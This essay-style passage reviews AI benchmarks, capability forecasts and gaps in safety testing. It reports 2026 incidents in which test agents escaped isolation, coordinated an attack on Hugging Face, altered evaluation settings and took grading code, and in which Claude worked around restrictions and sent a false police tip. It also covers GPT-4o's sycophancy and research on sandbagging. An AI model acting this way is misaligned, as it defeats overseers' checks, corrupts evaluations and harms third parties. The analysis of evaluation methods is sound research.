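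Even people close to these measurements underestimated the pace. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by early March. The uncertainty ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly everything in the test. METR (2026) had enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 that January, but by May it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

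In November METR published a new version of its benchmark with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, or about 11 months at that rate.

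The trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed much more, rising by 28–47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual programmers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

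A steady doubling need not mean steady progress, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so getting from three minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Forecasters who extend the line assume that the relationship between how long a task takes a person and how hard it is for AI will hold for tasks of weeks or months. METR has few tasks that long and often has to estimate how long they would take a person.

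### Messier tasks and human graders

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In the original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, such as those with unclear goals or an environment that changes during the work. But they improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy tasks, which suggests that success on messy tasks will come later rather than not at all.

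METR also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result. In a small 2025 study, it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing work that reviewers checked was good enough to use as it was, because it lacked documentation or proper tests or was badly written. The model is now old, so the numbers are weak evidence about current agents. But the gap came from how the work was graded, and a forecaster with only the automatic results would have missed it.

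*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that depend on judgment to METR's November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are nonetheless improving at designing tests too, with newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the staff's verdict, unless a design can meet the minimum standard without being worth using.

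Companies have begun to publish figures on the work their staff give to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents doing AI research inside the company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They did 79% of the checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of the hardest coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

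Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal work with the trend in METR's chart. At 80% reliability, Naam puts the best models' benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes in Google's. The benchmark figure is therefore 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. When the same models are compared on both measures, the ratios are 33 and 41.

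These ratios exaggerate the problem. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from another index of AI ability, not from direct measurements. The ratios also depend heavily on the choice of 80%. If OpenAI's agents finish almost half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon is about two or three hours, more than ten times the 80% figure. In an office, even a short request can fail because it is vague or depends on something only the staff know, so shortening the task doesn't help as much as it does on METR's test. But even a 50% horizon of two or three hours is far shorter than a working week, and someone who used the chart to predict how much of a company's research AI could do alone would have been badly misled.

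### Do scores on different tests rise together?

A narrow set of tests needn't mislead anyone if models that do well on them also do well at everything else, and there is good evidence that they do. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared about 100 language models on standard benchmarks and found that a single underlying number per model accounted for about 80% of the variation in their scores. It also accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using simple tests with no tools or long tasks. A forecaster in 2023 could therefore have learned something about agentic ability from benchmarks that didn't measure it.

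Epoch AI uses the same idea to combine many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and chooses the values that best fit

score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

If *a* is 1, a model whose ability rises from 1 to 2 goes from 73% to 88% on a test of difficulty 0, and from 12% to 27% on a test of difficulty 3. The same change in ability raises both scores, so the index can keep rising after the easier test is saturated.

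Correlations like these are partly an effect of time, since developers spent more on newer models, which tended to make them better at everything. When Epoch's Greg Burnham looked for a second pattern in the scores, he found what he called "Claudiness". Anthropic's models were better at agentic tasks, and worse at mathematics and vision, than their general level would suggest, so a developer can evidently improve one kind of ability more than others.

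Benchmarks seem to predict which model is better at open-ended work, but not whether it is good enough. The three models with scores on both SWE-bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index ranked in the same order on both. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. All six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

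The evidence on social ability is more mixed. In EQ-Bench, which Samuel Paech introduced in 2023, models rate the emotions of characters in a written dialogue. Their scores had a correlation of 0.97 with their MMLU scores, but both benchmarks have answer keys. Social behaviour with real people depends much more on how a developer trains and instructs the model. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a persona and only 36% when it didn't, though its benchmark scores would have been the same in both cases.

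Persuasion follows a similar pattern. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it as much as 27% more persuasive. Larger models were also more persuasive, but size mattered less than training or instructions. A forecaster who watched only general benchmarks could have predicted that models would understand people better but missed how quickly a company could make an existing model more persuasive.

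### The forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in 2025. The project's forecasts have erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which they later raised to about 75%. By November they thought AI was speeding up research five months earlier than the scenario had assumed.

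The group had relied on METR's time horizon to predict when AI would replace human programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be, and people disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. To try to correct for these weaknesses, the group added two measures in August that don't come from tests: companies' revenue and how much faster programmers say they work with AI.

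Their next forecast nevertheless depended heavily on benchmark scores. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. They also see a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The biggest single reason for these forecasts was a METR report on Anthropic.

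METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, explains that METR's main estimate uses an internal index called AECI, which combines many tests into one score. Most of those tests have a clear goal and a result that can be checked. Before October 2025 the index rose by about 15 points a year, and since then by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current increase. On the simplest reading, AI has therefore made progress

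1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

times as fast, which matches the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November.

The result depends heavily on how METR estimated the difficulty of the tests. Under other assumptions, the index rose between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, and the same calculation gives results from 1.1 to 2.5. METR acknowledges that the 80% is a guess, and the public version of its report omits the evidence for ruling out growth in computing power as the cause. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence, so outsiders cannot check the most influential number in the forecast.

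Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, and not all of them start from test scores.

| Method | Main evidence | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research judgment | Overall pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up | What staff say about their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Share of research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
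| Extend the speed-up gained per ECI point | Benchmark index and METR's estimate | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, restricted to runs that match METR's 1.7 | METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The two methods that use reports from inside companies give dates only months later than the full model's, so benchmarks alone did not produce the prediction. Both methods have other weaknesses, because staff may overstate how much AI helps them, and an AI that takes over more and more of the listed tasks may still be unable to decide which research is worth doing.

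The forecasters call that last ability "research taste", and the February date depends on it. In the middle case of the restricted model, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. METR's test-design task is one of the few direct checks on AI's research taste, and the staff who read the results found nothing they could use.

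## Does safety testing have the same gaps?

A *safety evaluation* is a test of whether an AI system can or does behave in harmful ways, and many of these tests are ordinary benchmarks. A forecaster misled by a narrow test can publish a correction, but a company that relies on a narrow safety test may learn what it missed only after millions of people have started using the model.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sort safety tests into three layers. With false information, for example, testers can check whether a model makes factual errors, whether people who read the errors believe them, and whether heavy use of the model damages trust in the news. Most tests are in the first layer, which takes the fewest resources to test because it needs only the model.

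### Counting the tests

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 safety evaluations that appeared between January 2018 and December 2023. Most examined a model's output on its own, and few looked at how people respond to it or at effects on society. The collection included 95 tests for stereotyped or offensive output but few for harm to people's autonomy, such as a chatbot exploiting a lonely user's trust. It included four tests of audio and none of video.

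They partly blame habit, since AI practitioners know and like automated benchmarks. Their example begins in 2018, when two groups of researchers wrote sentences to test whether a program could work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair", a program that associates mechanics with men may decide that "she" is the customer. Developers of large language models later used these sentences to measure social bias in general, and people who tested image generators copied the pairing of gender and jobs. Almost a quarter of the 95 tests measured bias this way, which leaves out age, religion, disability and much else. Researchers had come to treat ImageNet's picture categories as a measure of vision in general in much the same way.

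The collection ends in 2023, before most AI agents existed. A later review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), covers 210 safety benchmarks.

| Feature | Benchmarks, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Uses fixed test data | 186 (89%) |
| Covers only risks that its designers defined beforehand | 170 (81%) |
| Scores mainly by pass or fail | 166 (79%) |
| Tests single messages, not conversations | 143 (68%) |
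| Distinguishes between mild and severe harm | 36 (17%) |

Only two benchmarks could reveal dangers that nobody had foreseen, such as herding, in which interacting models follow one another. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative. The counts also don't reflect how widely each benchmark is used. Still, the preference for fixed, checkable tests is about as clear in safety benchmarks as in those that measure ability.

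### What a pass rate leaves out

In safety engineering, a risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A pass rate gives neither. To estimate the first, Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate by how common such requests are in real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, and a public collection of conversations with chatbots.

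| Type of request | Refused in the test | Such requests per million | Expected failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate or abuse | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,014 |

(The last column follows the formula. The paper's own figures for the bottom two rows don't match it and seem to have been swapped.) The model refused sexual requests more reliably than violent ones, but it would fail on sexual requests about six times as often because people make many more of them. This estimate is rough because the test prompts are deliberately harmful, while many real requests on the same subjects are innocent. It also gives a failure on self-harm the same weight as one on sexual content.

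Yu and colleagues built a small test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated that teenagers have about 46,200 such conversations a month with GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 with Claude Sonnet 5, so the same score can go with very different amounts of harm. These estimates of exposure rest partly on an assumption about how often teenagers ask for advice, and they don't show that anyone came to harm.

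Single-message tests also miss failures that first appear later in a conversation. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models that play characters, as companion apps do, in conversations of up to seven turns. The table groups the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe by when they first did so.

| Turn of the first unsafe reply | Share of unsafe conversations | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|
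| 1 | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| 2–3 | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| 4–5 | 27.6% | 13.8% |
| 6–7 | 15.9% | 8.0% |

A test that stopped after one reply would have missed more than four-fifths of these failures. A three-turn test would have caught over half of them and been much cheaper than a seven-turn test. The figures only weakly support the idea that a model becomes more likely to fail as a conversation goes on. First failures were most common in the second and third turns and then became rarer, although part of that decline is automatic because each conversation can have only one first failure.

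### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out how developers can follow them. The code lists abilities and tendencies that could lead to serious harm on a large scale. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks against 22 of these abilities and tendencies. They chose the model by comparing three candidates with human experts on 597 questions.

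| Item in the code | Matching questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make up facts | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Doing AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |

The choice of benchmarks explains much of the pattern of zeros. Four of the six are general tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, which were not designed to detect an AI evading its overseers. Prandi and colleagues left SecureBio, a biological safety test, out of the analysis, although they list it among the benchmarks that OpenAI and Anthropic reported using. They included Humanity's Last Exam even though no company reported using it in the documents they reviewed.

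The large numbers are also somewhat unreliable. The analysis counts many ordinary exam questions as tests of whether a model makes things up, because a model that doesn't know the answer may invent one. The MMLU total of 115,700 includes about 100,000 practice questions that aren't part of the test whose scores companies report. Prandi and colleagues calculate that 88% of all the questions bear on "harmful manipulation", but only because they count made-up facts and bias as components of it. Only 0.3% of the questions are about persuasion or deception itself.

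Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also arrange specialised, often confidential tests with organisations such as METR, but argue that a regulator or customer can't rely on evidence that isn't public. That is a fair point about accountability, but the study doesn't show that developers leave these dangers untested. It shows that popular general benchmarks can't demonstrate compliance with the code.

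### What developers disclose

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. A report scored 0 on a subject it didn't mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test.

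Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside studies scored 2.64. This comparison makes outside studies look better than they should, because the researchers found them by searching for each subject. A paper on bias was almost certain to discuss bias, whereas a developer that didn't mention it got a zero.

Changes over time within developers' own reports are better evidence. The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Developers had already shown they could report electricity use and emissions, so a lack of methods can't explain the drop. One developer told the researchers that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said evaluations often go ahead only when they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation.

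Offensive content received the most consistent attention. Interviewees said this was because it is easier to define and measure than most social harms and because it embarrasses companies. Ease of measurement and commercial interest both favored testing in that case, but the record on environmental impact shows that companies may stop reporting something measurable when the numbers are unwelcome. The study covers only what developers published, so some may have run tests without publishing the results.

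### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). (Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's tendency to flatter and agree.)

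OpenAI had made several changes to the model's training, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Like other preference training, the new reward favored responses people like, and people often like agreement.

OpenAI did test the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured flattery, although its researchers had been discussing the problem. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

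Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its launch process, block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when the metrics looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

This episode supports the critics in one respect, because a company with plenty of test scores trusted them over people who had talked to the model. But the behaviour could be measured, since OpenAI was able to write a test for flattery once it decided to. The user trial involved real people in ordinary conversations, which is what critics of automated benchmarks ask for. It missed the flattery because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people like being flattered.

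### Persuasion in company rules

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a December 2023 draft on how it would handle severe risks, listed persuasion as one of four dangers to track. The others were hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. A new version in April 2025 dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

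Other companies moved in the opposite direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes most company frameworks as concentrating on weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour, but reports that several developers added harmful manipulation in 2025. Google DeepMind was one of them. All these companies had the same difficulty measuring persuasion, so that difficulty alone can't explain why OpenAI removed it in the same year that others added it. OpenAI may have judged that a rule against misuse would do more good than a threshold for ability.

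Two experiments from 2026 show that researchers can measure persuasion, though not cheaply. In June, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Because people gave real money, the donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than answers to a questionnaire.

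Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied slower influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Their chatbot secretly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point among the 3,160 participants. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted it by 21 points.

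Harm hardly built up over repeated use here, although critics of short tests expect it to. A one-session test would have found the larger effect. However, the two treatments differed in more than length. The open chatbot could concentrate on the policy, while the covert one had to wait for an opening, and some of its users may rarely have discussed the policy. An average shift of one point could also matter in a close election if a popular chatbot had the same effect on millions of voters. No experiment on individuals can settle that question, which belongs to Weidinger and colleagues' third layer.

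### Agents that acted outside the test

Unlike a chess program, an AI agent uses tools on real computers, so it may be able to act on the systems that are testing it. Two reports from 2026 describe agents doing things their testers had not expected.

In July, agents that were supposed to be isolated during an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, five agents also reached its research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code.

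Every score rests on the assumption that the system worked on the assigned task, alone if the rules require it, and had no access to the grading. Those assumptions failed here, so a high score could have reflected skill at the task, help from other agents or knowledge of the grader. The more important finding was that hundreds of agents could coordinate an attack. The test wasn't designed to measure this, and METR found it by examining what the agents had done.

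Two months before the break-in, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identified a gap of this kind. Of the 40 agent safety benchmarks it compared, nine dealt mainly with groups of agents. None tested how failures spread between agents, or what coordination might develop over a long period, in systems that companies run. OpenAI's agents were in a test, not a product, but they behaved in a way that these benchmarks did not check for.

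Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, from October 2026, describes smaller incidents in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases it met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site's operators treated the tip as spam, but the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the incident.

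Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This protects the public but makes the tests less realistic, because testers can't see how an agent would treat real websites if it only has access to imitations. Organisers of a chess match don't face this trade-off, because a realistic match is also harmless.

In both cases the companies did test agents on long tasks with tools, but they mistakenly treated an open-ended task as if it had the fixed boundaries of a game. Testers also usually assume that a system is doing its best. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites research on "sandbagging", which showed that people can program a model to do badly on chosen tests, so a model with a dangerous ability could be made to look safe.

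### Is there a right answer to score against?

Lotfi and colleagues argue that safety testing has a more basic problem than missing tests, which is that no fact settles whether a system is safe enough or in line with human values. People have to work out the standard together, and they keep revising it. By contrast, whether a photograph shows a bird doesn't depend on who is judging, and the rules of Go are settled before play begins. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that building a safety benchmark means picking one answer to an unsettled question, and that researchers then compete to score well on it.

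As evidence, Lotfi and colleagues cite the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who showed in 2017 that reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and a program flags those it expects to default.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Reliable payers flagged by mistake | 10 | 4 |
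| Share of flags that are right | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Share of defaulters caught | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Share of reliable payers flagged | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

The program is equally accurate for both groups on two measures, but a reliable payer in Group 1 is four times as likely to lose a loan. Better engineering can't fully remove the conflict. If *p* is the share of a group that would default, *v* the share of flags that are right and *c* the share of defaulters caught, then

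share of reliable payers flagged = *c* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

When *p* differs between the groups, a program that sometimes flags the wrong people can't make all three shares equal. A computer can calculate each share exactly, but the bank can't work out from data alone which ones it ought to equalise.

Lotfi and colleagues worry that researchers will settle on convenient measures of safety, such as how often a model refuses a request, before anyone has checked that these track what matters. A 2024 study cited in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* offers some evidence for this concern. It found that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general ability. A developer could therefore make a model more capable and advertise the higher benchmark score as an improvement in safety. Lotfi and colleagues add that such a measure becomes much harder to change once regulators write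 it into law.

They want more room for people from philosophy, political science and other fields. They cite backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, as a precedent for help from outside AI. Its mathematical core appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on numerical errors, with no mention of neural networks.

The argument fits fairness and flattery well. OpenAI had a score for what users liked, but somebody still had to decide how much agreement is too much. The argument fits the incidents of July 2026 less well, because people don't need a shared theory of human values to see that an agent has broken into another company's website, and a program could check for that automatically. Lotfi and colleagues exempt practical matters such as energy use from their argument but treat all of safety as contested, which seems too broad. Many dangerous actions are easy to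 recognise. It is harder to decide how unlikely they must be before a company may release a model.

### What else could explain the gaps?

Safety researchers thought about the missing abilities early. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous abilities that developers should test for in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, including deception, persuasion, political strategy and long-term planning. But these abilities are much harder to test for than to name, and seven months later Rauh and colleagues still found few tests that involved people.

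Safety tests of agents have since become routine. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* concludes that most types of risk from agents now have at least one dedicated benchmark. Seven benchmarks, for example, cover attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory for it to use later. On this evidence, safety testers no longer ignore agents, though the complaint about groups of agents still holds.

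Cost and time explain some of the remaining gaps. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) warns that governments and companies overestimate how many good safety tests exist and underestimate how long it takes to build one. Apollo Research makes such tests, so it has an interest in this claim, but the experiments on persuasion support it. If a company repeated the eight-week study before every update, it would need thousands of volunteers and would have to delay each update by two months.

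Ethics also limits safety testing, because researchers can't give a depressed teenager a chatbot that may encourage self-harm just to see what happens. Yu and colleagues used written scenarios and simulated conversations for their mental health test, and a language model graded the replies. Its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of a sample of 30. Most disagreements occurred when a reply implied something without stating it, and such implications matter in a conversation with a troubled person. Testers who avoid harming people may therefore end up with automatic scoring again, for reasons unrelated to contests.

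None of the coverage studies traces a gap to a famous match. Rauh and colleagues come closest to a historical explanation when they point to practitioners' fondness for automated benchmarks, but that habit comes from the common task framework, which had no public audience. There is better direct evidence for commercial interest, because developers told Reuel and colleagues that it decides which tests they run. Unlike habit or cost, it also explains why companies stopped reporting environmental figures they already knew how to produce.
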